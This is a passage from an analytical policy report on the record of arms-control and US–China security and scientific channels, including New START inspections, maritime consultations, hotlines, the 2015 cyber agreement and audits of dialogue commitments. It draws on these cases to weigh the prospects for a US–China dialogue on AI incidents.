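| New START warheads, 2012 to 2018 | 1,737 to 1,350 | 1,492 to 1,444 |
| New START launchers and bombers, 2012 to 2018 | 1,040 to 800 | 881 to 779 |

In March 2012 Russia was already below New START's warhead limit, while the United States still had to remove nearly 200 warheads. Figures in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty* show that Russia's total then rose to almost 1,800 before falling again. The treaty permitted this because its limits did not take effect until February 2018.

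The Soviet Union had a strategic reason to accept the larger cut under the INF Treaty. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could hit targets in the Soviet Union within minutes, whereas Soviet missiles of this class could not reach the continental United States. Removing one American missile could therefore be worth more to Moscow than keeping one of its own. Although the treaty's symmetrical rule led to unequal cuts, the exchange was still arguably reciprocal in value.

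### Inspections by quota

New START allowed each country 18 inspections a year. Ten were at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places that held only non-deployed ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

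Even a small sample can deter cheating. If one side has put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles and inspectors choose missiles at random, ten inspections have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one of the altered missiles. Over three years and 30 inspections, the chance rises to about 96%.

The United States and Russia tried to keep pace with each other's inspections under New START. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that when Russia announced an inspection, the United States would announce one about a day later. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, a State Department tally, lists 14 American inspections and 12 Russian ones as of October 2012. But the Arms Control Association counted 252 inspections in the treaty's first seven years, so both sides used their full quotas of 18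 a year.

The countries also exchanged full data on their forces every six months and sent notices through the risk reduction centers whenever a weapon moved or changed status. By February 2018 they had sent more than 14,700 notices, or nearly six a day. They exchanged telemetry, the flight data that a missile transmits during a test, for up to five launches a year. A Bilateral Consultative Commission met at least twice a year to deal with disputes, much as the Standing Consultative Commission had done. In one dispute, Washington said it had converted submarine launchers and bombers so that they no longer counted, but Russia was not satisfied with the conversions.

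### How New START came apart

The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic, as the Arms Control Association reported, and never resumed them. The commission last met in October 2021, according to the association's *Russian Delay of Scheduled Meeting on New START Irresponsible*.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russia and the United States argued about reciprocity. Moscow banned American inspections that August, saying that US travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out and gave Washington "unilateral advantages". The State Department (2023) replied that it had been ready to receive Russian inspectors since June 2022 and that Moscow had not announced a visit since February 2020. Each side was still formally entitled to 18 inspections a year, but they disagreed about whether Russia could use its own.

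In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, citing hostile Western actions, and Russia stopped sending the data and notices that the treaty required. The United States began withholding its own data in March and its notices in June. This tit-for-tat response did not bring Russia back to cooperation. Russia's main grievance was American support for Ukraine, and it was evidently willing to lose some information about American missiles. It did promise to stay within the treaty's numerical limits and to keep announcing test launches.

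The breakdown offers a rare chance to estimate how much the inspections and data had contributed to verification. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not greatly exceeded the treaty's limits in 2024, but it could not rule out that Russia had exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The United States could therefore rule out a large violation using only satellites and other intelligence. The treaty's procedures would have reduced the remaining uncertainty, though the State Department added that they would not have eliminated it.

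In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Trump called this a "good idea", but Washington never formally answered and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Trump administration wants a broader agreement that covers Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and addresses China's growing arsenal. Beijing says that Russia and the United States must make cuts first.

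The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* argues that the practice of keeping arms control separate from other disputes is probably over. Russian officials now openly reject it because, they say, it lets Washington choose the topics. The 2026 AI Dialogue grew out of trade talks, so it was never separate. The link to trade gives Bessent and He reasons to keep meeting, but a tariff dispute could also interrupt an exchange about AI incidents.

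### Sharing the lock: permissive action links

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. The weapon will not arm without the right code, even in the hands of a thief or a rogue officer. Early versions were simple combination locks, while later ones disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because allied troops had custody of aircraft and missiles that carried those weapons.

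American officials also wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks, since an unauthorized Soviet launch could kill millions of Americans. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, hoping Moscow would notice. The United States asked for nothing in return. Sharing made sense even if the Soviet government never reciprocated, because the United States benefited from the lower risk of a Soviet accident.

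RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses this case to argue for contact between American and Chinese experts now. RAND attributes the success with the Soviet Union partly to earlier US-Soviet engagement, and says that a lack of such engagement hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances tended to favor sharing.

There were other reasons for not sharing the technology. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had declined to share it with China in the early 1990s for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. The same fear arose over Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001. Some US policymakers also thought that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could increase the danger. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a further obstacle,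 because it limits the nuclear help that can be given to countries it does not recognize as nuclear-weapon states. Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden off switch. Instead of sharing the locks, Washington paid for training and physical security.

The case of coded warhead locks supports sharing safety concepts with a rival more strongly than it supports sharing detailed designs. McNaughton could explain in a speech why a coded lock was useful, and Soviet engineers could design their own. By the 1990s the best locks were deep inside the warhead, so teaching someone to build one meant discussing the warhead itself. Earlier contact might have made that conversation easier, but the information would have been just as sensitive.

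### Missiles and models

AI safety methods are harder to separate from the technology they protect. RAND's examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it can also make the model more useful or teach it to follow Communist Party ideology. Likewise, developers could use a test of a model's hacking ability to train it to hack. RAND therefore prefers topics such as risk management and incident reporting. It argues that the United States could learn from China on these topics, since China's AI regulations already require some incident reporting.

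AI models are also harder to count than missiles. Under New START, every missile had a unique identifier, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fueled missile left its factory at Votkinsk. An AI model is a set of files that someone can copy, and a government that counted every declared copy would still not know about the undeclared ones. Officials could count data centers and advanced chips, but that would measure a country's computing capacity and reveal little about how its models behave.

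Ownership matters as much. A government can order its navy's captains to keep clear and can open its own missile bases, but companies own most advanced AI models, so a government that promises information about them must first get it from the companies. Inspections could also harm the companies more than they harm a military. Inspectors can count warheads under covers that hide their design, but testers have to use a model to find out what it can do, and the more access they get, the more they can learn about how to build a competitor.

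These differences are most serious for agreements that limit numbers. The Incidents at Sea Agreement never depended on counting ships, and the risk reduction centers transmit notices about events as well as objects. Similar arrangements for AI would need a clear definition of a reportable incident and a legal way for companies to report incidents to the government, but not an inventory of models.

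### The mechanisms few people remember

Historians and diplomats tend to study arrangements that lasted. Even if the Standing Consultative Commission was private and had technical advisers, concluding that these features made it work requires evidence that failed arrangements lacked them.

Some efforts that failed had much the same features as those that succeeded. In 1958 experts from Western and communist countries met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks. The Western side wanted a technical study of inspection methods, while the Soviet side wanted to discuss political proposals, and the conference ended after about six weeks without an agreement. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a joint center in Moscow for sharing warnings of missile launches. Its purpose was similar to that of the risk reduction centers, but it never opened.

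Timing also makes the successes look better. The INF Treaty, the risk reduction centers and the Joint Verification Experiment all date from 1987 and 1988, when Gorbachev was trying to end the confrontation. Good relations may have produced both the mechanisms and the restraint that people later credited to the mechanisms. A study's findings also depend on when it ends. An evaluator would have called New START a success in February 2018, when both sides had met its limits and had completed seven years of inspections. Five years later, the inspections and data exchanges had stopped.

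The Incidents at Sea Agreement and the Standing Consultative Commission are better evidence, because they kept working through some years of poor US-Soviet relations, including those after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. They also required relatively little of either side, which may be why they survived. A fairer test would track every proposed mechanism from the start, including those that governments rejected or never opened, or would try a successful design with a different pair of rivals. One such trial began in January 1998, when the US and Chinese defense ministries signed their own agreement on maritime consultations.

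## What earlier US–China security and scientific channels show

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which US Defense Secretary William Cohen signed in Beijing in January 1998, had the same purpose as the Incidents at Sea Agreement but none of its rules. In the Congressional Research Service report *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, Kan (2014) described it as an agreement to "talk about talking". The two militaries agreed to meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air but set no procedures for a crisis. American officials avoided calling it an "Incidents at Sea" agreement because of that name's Cold War associations.

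### Maritime talks without rules

In July 2000 Randy Schriver, a former Pentagon country director for China, called the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) a successful confidence-building measure. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. The fighter pilot died, and China held the EP-3's 24 American crew members for 11 days after they made an emergency landing on Hainan.

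The United States considers its surveillance lawful beyond 12 nautical miles from China's coast, while China objects to it anywhere in its 200-nautical-mile exclusive economic zone. American officers therefore want to make encounters safer, while Chinese officers want to reduce their number. At a meeting in Honolulu in October 2010, the Chinese delegation refused to accept that a future collision could be an accident, because it believed continued American operations would be to blame.

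American and Soviet ships had harassed each other in many seas, so both navies gained from restraint. Most US–Chinese encounters, by contrast, took place near China, where a safety rule mainly protected American crews. That has begun to change as the Chinese navy sails farther from home. In 2014, for example, China sent an intelligence ship to watch a naval exercise off Hawaii in which four of its own ships were taking part.

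The talks moved slowly. The two militaries needed eight years to arrange their first joint search-and-rescue exercise, in 2006, and held no MMCA meetings in 2007. In November 2014 the defense ministries agreed on written rules for encounters between ships, and in 2015 they added rules for aircraft. China suspended the talks in 2022, as the South China Morning Post reported, but they resumed in April 2024 and have since taken place about every six months. The two sides last met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and reviewed how they had carried out the rules over the past year, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

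The two militaries still describe these meetings differently. After the Honolulu session in May 2026, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) described "discussions between operators" about unsafe encounters. The Chinese navy's statement, quoted in *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication* (Jiang, 2026), linked the meeting to the consensus between the two presidents and stressed "equality and respect".

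It is hard to credit the meetings with making flights safer. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. This run of intercepts began while the talks were still going on. American officials then reported that risky intercepts fell markedly after Biden and Xi met in November 2023, several months before the talks resumed. Improved relations probably explain both the safer flights and the resumption of talks.

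### The telephone nobody answered

Admiral Joseph Prueher commanded American forces in the Pacific during the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis. When a Chinese naval officer later asked what he had been thinking at the time, Prueher replied, "I remember wishing I had your telephone number." By 2001, Prueher was the US ambassador in Beijing and had numbers to call. But Kan wrote that immediately after the EP-3 collision, neither the Chinese foreign ministry nor the military answered the phone or returned calls.

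A hotline between the US and Chinese presidents was set up in 1998. Elmgren and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on it went unanswered in 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001.

The Pentagon formally proposed a separate line between the two defense establishments in February 2004, and the two sides signed an agreement on this Defense Telephone Link in 2008. An American admiral first used it that May to discuss flying relief supplies to earthquake victims in Sichuan. Defense Secretary Robert Gates did not use it in March 2009, when Chinese vessels harassed American surveillance ships. The Chinese military did not agree to use it regularly until 2011. By 2013, defense chiefs were using it for routine conversations.

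Elmgren and Koh point out that a caller has to give 48 hours' notice. That suits a scheduled talk between ministers but is of little use in the hours after a collision. In February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The Chinese military did not connect the call, and China's defense ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

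There are at least two possible reasons for the silence. Chinese officers may be unable to say anything until their political leaders have settled on a position, in which case faster equipment would not help. Or they may prefer to keep the Americans guessing. Kurt Campbell, a former US assistant secretary of state, argued in 2014 that China tries to deter by creating uncertainty, and that closer contact between the two militaries would therefore weaken deterrence. An incident channel for AI would be more likely to work if the first explanation is right, because leaders could authorize certain messages in advance.

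### Suspension as a message

China has often cut off military contacts to protest American policy on Taiwan. It did so after the United States announced arms sales in 2007, 2008 and 2010. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China canceled the maritime talks, the defense policy talks and a planned call between commanders. It also suspended talks on climate change and several kinds of police cooperation. China never formally suspended the telephone link, but nobody used it during the crisis.

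Washington has also restricted military contacts. It suspended them after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, and after the 2001 collision Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved them only case by case.

American and Chinese officials also have different ideas about how to build trust. A 1999 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, which Kan summarizes, called their approaches "diametrically opposed". The Americans started with contacts between lower-ranking officers and hoped that understanding would spread upwards, while the Chinese wanted to agree on strategy before starting practical activities. Chen Zhou, a Chinese military researcher, said in 2011 that Western armed forces treated transparency as the basis for trust, whereas China's required trust before transparency.

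The side that values contacts less can suspend them as punishment and lose little. If American officers want a meeting more than Chinese officers do, Beijing can cancel it and ask for something in return for resuming. Kan describes repeated cycles of this kind. Some American critics concluded that the Pentagon should make fewer eager requests.

### How reciprocity became a test

American suspicion that China was benefiting more from these exchanges led Congress to restrict them. Section 1201 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000 bars the defense secretary from authorizing contacts with the Chinese military that would "create a national security risk due to an inappropriate exposure". It lists 12 sensitive areas, including nuclear operations, surveillance, advanced logistics, military space operations and access to defense laboratories. Search-and-rescue and humanitarian work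 are exempt.

Section 1201 restricts what American forces may show China, regardless of what China offers in return. The section addressed reciprocity through a required annual report, in which the defense secretary had to assess what each side expected to gain. Rumsfeld made reciprocity and transparency explicit aims when he reviewed the contacts in 2001. That December, two of the law's initiators, Senator Bob Smith and Representative Dana Rohrabacher, complained to him that the exchanges lacked reciprocity and gave China useful military information.

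Rumsfeld classified several of the Pentagon's reports, and from 2010 to 2014 the department missed its reporting deadline every year. The department also certified its own compliance, although Kan suggested that an outside observer could certify it.

In practice, people judged reciprocity in military exchanges by counting visits. *U.S.-China Security Management*, a RAND study (Pollpeter 2004), reports that Americans visited 51 Chinese military units between 1993 and 1999, while Chinese delegations visited 71 American ones between 1994 and 1999. The gap of 20 alone does not show that the exchanges were unfair, because the totals leave out what visitors learned. In 1998 China refused to let Defense Secretary Cohen see its national command center and instead took him to an air defense center that a former American attaché called a "hollow shell". The next year the Pentagon turned down Chinese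 requests to observe two major combat exercises. The study disputed the Pentagon's claim that Americans had seen only "showcase" units. American visitors were the first foreigners to see several Chinese bases and weapons, and two former attachés maintained that they learned something from every trip.

Equal access would also have been riskier for China, whose officers, like the Soviet officers in the arms-control talks, regarded secrecy as protection for the weaker side. The Center for Naval Analyses warned that using reciprocity as a measure of progress was "sure to lead to disappointment".

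Pollpeter wanted to drop reciprocity as an issue and concentrate on managing dangers, and he thought visits to lower-level facilities were less likely to work. In NBR's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations*, the political scientist Andrew Erickson instead favored "equitable reciprocity" and put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to change the law. Even so, both favored communication that prevents incidents, and neither required equal numbers of visits.

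China's military calls section 1201 an obstacle to better relations, but Admiral Robert Willard, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2010 that no exchange at the time came close to the law's limits. The law covers only military contacts that the defense secretary authorizes, so it would not apply to a Treasury-led meeting on AI between civilians.

### Scientists, laboratories and a glossary

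The oldest of these channels began in 1988, when the arms-control committee of the US National Academies started meeting with a group of Chinese scientists. In 2008 the two groups published an English–Chinese glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms. The dialogue was still going on in 2020, according to *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020), a volume by American and Chinese participants in nuclear dialogues.

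Translation problems could affect the substance of discussions. American experts used "strategic stability" to mean that neither side would be tempted to strike first in a crisis or start an arms race, while many Chinese experts used it to mean a more general balance of military power. These Chinese experts also rejected the idea that the two countries deterred each other, because they associated deterrence with coercion and described China's nuclear strategy as purely defensive.

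A glossary can record such differences without resolving them, and participants in the Track 1.5 nuclear dialogue were still debating terminology after 2009. But a glossary is one of the few products of these channels that non-participants can use. AI negotiators might want one that covers "loss of control" or "incident".

American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories had a shorter relationship. The US Departments of State and Energy began arranging contacts in 1994, and from 1996 to 1998 scientists exchanged visits and worked on ways to protect and keep track of nuclear material. The United States ended the program after a House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American nuclear weapons secrets. Stanford scholars published a critique of the committee's report, but the exchanges did not resume.

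The laboratory program had a narrow technical agenda and the right experts, and both countries had an interest in preventing the theft of nuclear material. But the visiting scientists worked for institutions that also designed bombs, which made any contact look suspicious once relations worsened. AI companies face a similar problem because the engineers who know most about a model's dangers also know how to build it. Roberts recalls that Chinese experts later used the episode to argue that working-level cooperation could backfire if leaders did not trust each other.

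### Fifteen years of Track 1.5 nuclear dialogue

From 2004 to 2019, experts, serving officials and military officers from the two countries held 22 meetings on nuclear weapons, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million on them, or roughly $230,000 a meeting. The Beijing meetings grew from 29 participants in 2004 to more than 80 after 2009, when China's missile force began sending officers.

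The two sides explained their policies, ran tabletop exercises and discussed how a war over Taiwan might turn nuclear. In 2008 the Americans watched their Chinese counterparts argue about whether China should keep its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general who contributed to Roberts's volume, wrote that the American team eventually stopped questioning whether the promise was genuine, though it still doubted China would keep it in extreme circumstances.

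The Americans also learned why one of their reassurances had failed. Washington had said for years that its missile defenses were too limited to stop a large Chinese attack. Chinese experts replied that China planned only to retaliate with the few missiles that survived a first strike, and that even a limited defense might stop those.

This information was valuable, but neither government did much with it. Both had a gap between expertise and authority. The United States did not change its reassurances or say whether it accepted that the two countries were vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons. Chinese experts apparently agreed unanimously that Beijing should accept the American invitation to official talks on strategic stability, but the Communist Party rejected their advice.

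Roberts judged the dialogue a success. He credited it with explaining each side's strategy, correcting misperceptions and training younger experts, but he was disappointed that it had produced no shared view of the risks, no positive vision of the relationship and no official talks. Some American participants thought China had gained more, partly because it learned to criticize American policy more effectively. Their view gets some support from Roberts's remark that the number of Chinese experts grew while the number of American experts did not.

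Roberts, who took part in the dialogue and co-organized it for a time, says it started without clear objectives beyond "mutual demystification". Any verdict on the dialogue would be firmer if the sponsors had written down in 2004 what they hoped to learn. Santoro (2022), who studied the same dialogues, thought their effect was hard to assess because no official talks had followed. Wheeler (2014), in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, advised the United States to continue such dialogues but not to expect too much from them.

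Some of the lessons are also out of date. Chinese experts told the Americans that China wanted a "lean and effective" nuclear force and would improve its quality more than its size. Roberts already doubted in 2020 that this was still true. The Pentagon estimated at the time that China had somewhat more than 200 warheads. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) put the number at about 600 and projected 1,000 by 2030. The experts may have described the policy accurately when they spoke, but a dialogue with experts gives little protection if leaders who don't take part in it later change their minds.

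The dialogue survived many political quarrels. Santoro found that arms sales to Taiwan made the mood tense but never stopped the substantive work. The dialogue ended partly because it was in decline. China was sending fewer senior people and had postponed the 2018 meeting in Beijing over American sanctions, and each session was producing less that was new. American officials had also threatened to stop these Track 1.5 talks unless China agreed to official Track 1 talks, and they decided they had to carry out the threat. China held no official nuclear talks for more than three years afterwards.

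### Two official attempts

Experts from the two defense ministries held an official seminar on nuclear issues at the Pentagon in April 2008. They had agreed on a second session, but it was postponed later that year when China suspended military exchanges over an arms sale to Taiwan.

On 6 November 2023 Mallory Stewart, a US assistant secretary of state, met Sun Xiaobo, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, in Washington. American officials suggested ways to reduce nuclear risks and later complained that China had not responded substantively. On 17 July 2024 the ministry announced that it had suspended discussions on another round of talks, again because of arms sales to Taiwan.

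China had reasons beyond Taiwan for avoiding such talks. It wanted Russia and the United States to cut their arsenals first, and its experts have long argued that the stronger power has a greater duty to be open. Critics in Washington suspected that Beijing simply wanted time to build more warheads. A suspension over arms sales is consistent with either view.

The same Chinese office deals with AI. Elmgren and Koh note that Sun is also the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs and co-chaired China's AI dialogue with the United Kingdom.

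### Did the 2015 cyber agreement work?

In September 2015 the Obama administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had benefited from hacking. During a state visit that month, Xi agreed with Obama that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to help its own companies. The deal did not cover spying on governments. The two sides also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime.

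The most cited evidence came from the security company FireEye in June 2016. It had recorded 262 break-ins by 72 suspected Chinese groups since early 2013, and found that break-ins had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Another company, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the agreement.

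People have offered several explanations for the decline:

- **American pressure.** In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking companies, and in 2015 it threatened sanctions. FireEye's figures fell most steeply in the summer before the agreement, which fits this explanation well.
- **Changes inside China.** Xi was reorganizing the armed forces and fighting corruption, and may have stopped officers from stealing secrets for private profit. This would have reduced hacking even without an agreement.
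- **Better concealment.** Work moved from military units to more skilled hackers connected with the Ministry of State Security. Security companies can count only the break-ins they notice, so a drop in the count could partly reflect a drop in detection.

Later evidence gave some support to the third explanation. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two men linked to that ministry with a campaign against companies that run other firms' computer systems. The campaign had begun around 2014 and continued through the supposedly quiet period.

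By then American officials had stopped defending the agreement. Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said in November 2018 that China had gone well beyond the agreement's bounds. China may have partly kept its promise and then abandoned it after the trade war started that year, or the hacking may never have stopped and investigators may have caught up with it. Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, calls the agreement "short-lived and unenforceable".

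The agreement's wording made the dispute almost impossible to settle. A break-in was a violation only if a government supported it and intended to help companies, and investigators can rarely establish either from network traces. The two governments also did not agree on a baseline, a list of cases or a common way of counting. With these, they could have agreed on whether the number of thefts was falling, even if they still argued about blame.

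### What went with survival

The table lists the eight channels. "Track 1" here includes soldiers and government scientists on official business.

| Channel | Type | Active | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms-control scientists | Track 2 | From 1988 | Still meeting in 2020 |
| Weapons laboratories | Track 1 | 1996–98 | Washington ended it after spying charges |
| Maritime agreement | Track 1 | From 1998 | Had several gaps; met in November 2026 |
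| Nuclear dialogue | Track 1.5 | 2004–19 | Washington withdrew funding |
| Official nuclear seminar | Track 1 | 2008 | Had one session |
| Defense Telephone Link | Track 1 | From 2008 | Still exists; China refused the 2023 call |
| Cyber agreement and dialogue | Track 1 | From 2015 | Lapsed as relations worsened |
| Official arms-control talks | Track 1 | 2023–24 | China suspended them after one round |

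Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use the maritime agreement as a model for AI and argue that dialogues can last if they have regular meetings, a narrow scope and value for both sides. The maritime talks have met these conditions at least since 2024. But the laboratory exchanges ended even though they were also narrow, and the Track 1.5 dialogue ended after 15 years of regular meetings, despite having defenders on both sides. The scientists' dialogue lasted longest, with a fairly broad agenda.

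The three channels that survived, like the more durable Cold War arrangements, require little of their participants. Naval officers can discuss how close a ship came without revealing anything secret, the scientists speak only for themselves, and governments can keep a telephone link without answering it. The maritime talks and the telephone link also rest on standing written agreements, so officials could resume them after a dispute without negotiating a new forum. The official nuclear talks had no such basis. But a channel that survives because it requires little may also achieve little, as the unanswered call of 2023 suggests.

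Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations. If design made no difference and four of the eight channels had a certain feature, there would still be a 4/56 chance, or about 7%, that all three survivors had it. Someone who checked seven unrelated features of this kind would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one that all three share. The cases' outcomes are also linked, since one dispute over Taiwan can stop several channels at once.

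Comparing one channel before and after a change would be more informative, because the countries and the subject stay the same. The maritime talks, with 16 years of meetings before the encounter rules and 12 years since, would allow this comparison if the two governments released consistent figures on dangerous encounters. A full list of cases would also include the three high-level agreements, in 1991, 1996 and 2006, that by Roberts's count failed to produce a lasting official dialogue on nuclear weapons.

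## How the results of past dialogues have been evaluated

A dialogue can continue for decades without achieving anything, so a few auditors and scholars have tried to find out what governments did after the meetings. Their studies cover trade talks, scientific exchanges and unofficial peace talks. Most of these studies began years after the dialogues did, which limited their findings.

### Counting China's promises

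The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined two economic dialogues with China in *U.S.-China Trade* (2014). The Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade had dealt with trade disputes since 1983. The Strategic and Economic Dialogue, which began in 2009, brought cabinet members together once a year to discuss topics ranging from the financial crisis to national parks. Dana Rohrabacher, one of the three congressmen who asked for the review, had earlier complained that military exchanges with China lacked reciprocity.

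GAO identified 298 Chinese commitments on trade and investment. The figures for the Strategic and Economic Dialogue include its predecessor, a smaller economic forum.

| | Joint Commission | Strategic and Economic Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2004–2012 | 2007–2013 |
| Commitments | 184 | 114 |
| Most common subject | Intellectual property (34%) | Investment (26%) |
| Made jointly with the United States | 24% | 75% |
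| With a stated deadline | 17% | 18% |

The auditors worked from the fact sheets that followed each annual meeting. They usually treated a bullet point as one commitment, and split a paragraph if it contained more than one planned action or idea. If China repeated a promise in a later year, they counted it again. Two analysts then assigned each commitment to up to three of 11 issue areas. They checked each other's work before the whole team discussed every item.

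GAO acknowledged that there was no single right way to count commitments. The Office of the US Trade Representative, which helped lead the Joint Commission, objected that totals could mislead because some commitments mattered far more than others. GAO also left out promises that the United States made alone, so its inventory can't show whether the two sides gave roughly equal amounts.

Only about 50 of the 298 commitments had a deadline. Treasury officials said both sides assumed that commitments from the Strategic and Economic Dialogue were due by the next annual meeting unless the text stated otherwise. That assumption is little help with an open-ended commitment, such as a promise to treat foreign investors fairly.

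Counting kept promises can also hide a lack of progress. In May 2010 China promised to submit a better offer to join a World Trade Organization agreement that opens government purchasing to foreign companies. It did so on time, but American officials wanted the offer to cover more state-owned companies and local governments. China promised a second offer that December and a third in May 2012, and delivered both. It promised another in 2013 but was still outside the agreement when GAO reported. A count would have shown three kept promises, although American companies had gained no rights under the agreement.

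American officials had a lot of information about what China was doing, but it was scattered among 16 working groups, embassy cables, industry contacts and briefing papers. The State Department kept one spreadsheet for the security side of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue. No single document covered the trade commitments of either that dialogue or the Joint Commission, although one Commerce Department employee kept a personal spreadsheet for the Joint Commission. Agencies could name only one commitment that measured success by a commercial result such as higher sales.

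Congress and the public had to piece together the results from nine annual reports on trade barriers. The auditors searched these reports for ten promises about pirated software and couldn't clearly establish what had happened to most of them. According to one 2013 report, American officials could not verify whether China's provincial governments had finished replacing pirated software, but a report published a month later described the work as finished.

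The review therefore mainly tested American record-keeping, and it did not calculate how many promises China had kept. GAO recommended clearer reporting with one main source. The Trade Representative's office then changed the China section of one report to match its other reports more closely, and named its annual report on China's World Trade Organization commitments as the main source. GAO therefore marked the recommendation as implemented. But in April 2017 Trump and Xi created a new economic dialogue that appeared to replace both earlier ones, and the Trade Representative's office had no defined role in it.

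### Did China keep its promises?

The National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP), a nonprofit that runs Track 2 meetings, worked with the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization, to evaluate the U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED). According to NCAFP's *Lessons Learned from the U.S.-China S&ED* (2021), they examined nearly 1,000 commitments that the two countries made in the dialogue between 2010 and 2016.

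NCAFP's *Strategic & Economic Dialogue Databases* describe how six researchers assessed the official list of results, taking about 150 entries each. For each entry, they identified the specific commitments, judged whether these could be measured, looked for public evidence and recorded any progress. They could not assess some entries, such as a promise to strengthen cooperation in Africa's Great Lakes region. The researchers also interviewed officials, mostly working-level Americans, about benefits that did not appear in the texts.

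The researchers concluded that China had kept the vast majority of its commitments. In The China Project's *What the U.S. got out of China engagement through the S&ED* (2021), one of them, Daniel Jasper, cited a promise to increase domestic consumption, which then rose by about six percentage points. But China had its own reasons to want more consumption after the 2008 financial crisis hurt its exports. Some officials interviewed also said the State and Treasury departments tended to credit the dialogue with results that did not depend on it.

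Jasper had two replies to the objection that China would have acted anyway. The first was that American officials at least helped to shape the changes, for example by commenting on draft laws. The second was that the years after 2017 offered a comparison, since the dialogue had ended and China moved away from US interests. The first reply is stronger, because an evaluator can compare a draft with the final law. The second is weak because a new American president, a trade war and a pandemic also affected relations.

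Susan Thornton, who oversaw the audit, had worked on the dialogue as an American diplomat, so she knew whom to ask but also had a personal stake in the findings. The public database partly makes up for this, since critics can check individual entries and submit corrections with sources.

Responsible Statecraft's *The evidence is in* (2021) used the audit to argue that annual meetings put pressure on officials to deliver. Anyone with the dates of the resulting laws and agreements could test this by checking whether officials completed an unusually large share of their promises in the weeks before each meeting.

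### The Kaysen report and the balance of benefits

The American and Soviet academies of sciences began exchanging researchers in 1959. By the mid-1970s each side's scientists were spending 167 person-months a year in the other country, but many Americans suspected that the Soviet visitors were learning more. The Twentieth Century Fund (1976), a research foundation, noted that in almost twenty years nobody had thoroughly and independently appraised the wider program of US–Soviet exchanges.

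In 1977 a panel under Carl Kaysen of Princeton University reviewed the academies' program for the US National Academy of Sciences. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) reports that the panel made a detailed list of the exchanges' purposes, which included training young scientists, gaining access to Soviet techniques, keeping track of Soviet research and reducing political tension. The panel then considered survey answers from more than 100 American participants.

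The panel concluded that American scientists had probably taught their Soviet colleagues more than they had learned from them, though it expected the balance to become more even. It still considered the program worthwhile because the United States had gained scientifically and, more importantly in the panel's view, had gained less tangible benefits such as a better knowledge of Soviet science. A country can gain from an exchange even if its rival gains more, so an evaluation should report what each side gained.

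Kaysen's panel was less worried about the loss of sensitive technology because the exchanges concentrated on basic research. Five years later, another academy panel found that Moscow had sometimes given exchange visitors information-gathering tasks outside their agreed fields. It also found that very little of the technology reaching the Soviet Union came through universities and open scientific contacts. Kaysen's panel had been broadly right about the scale of the problem, although some visitors did abuse the program.

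The main weakness of the Kaysen report is that it relied on one side's participants. American scientists could describe what they had learned, but they had to guess what their Soviet colleagues had learned. The panel also wrote its list of purposes 18 years after the exchanges began, too late to record what each side had known in 1959.

### Changed views, policy uptake and useful relationships

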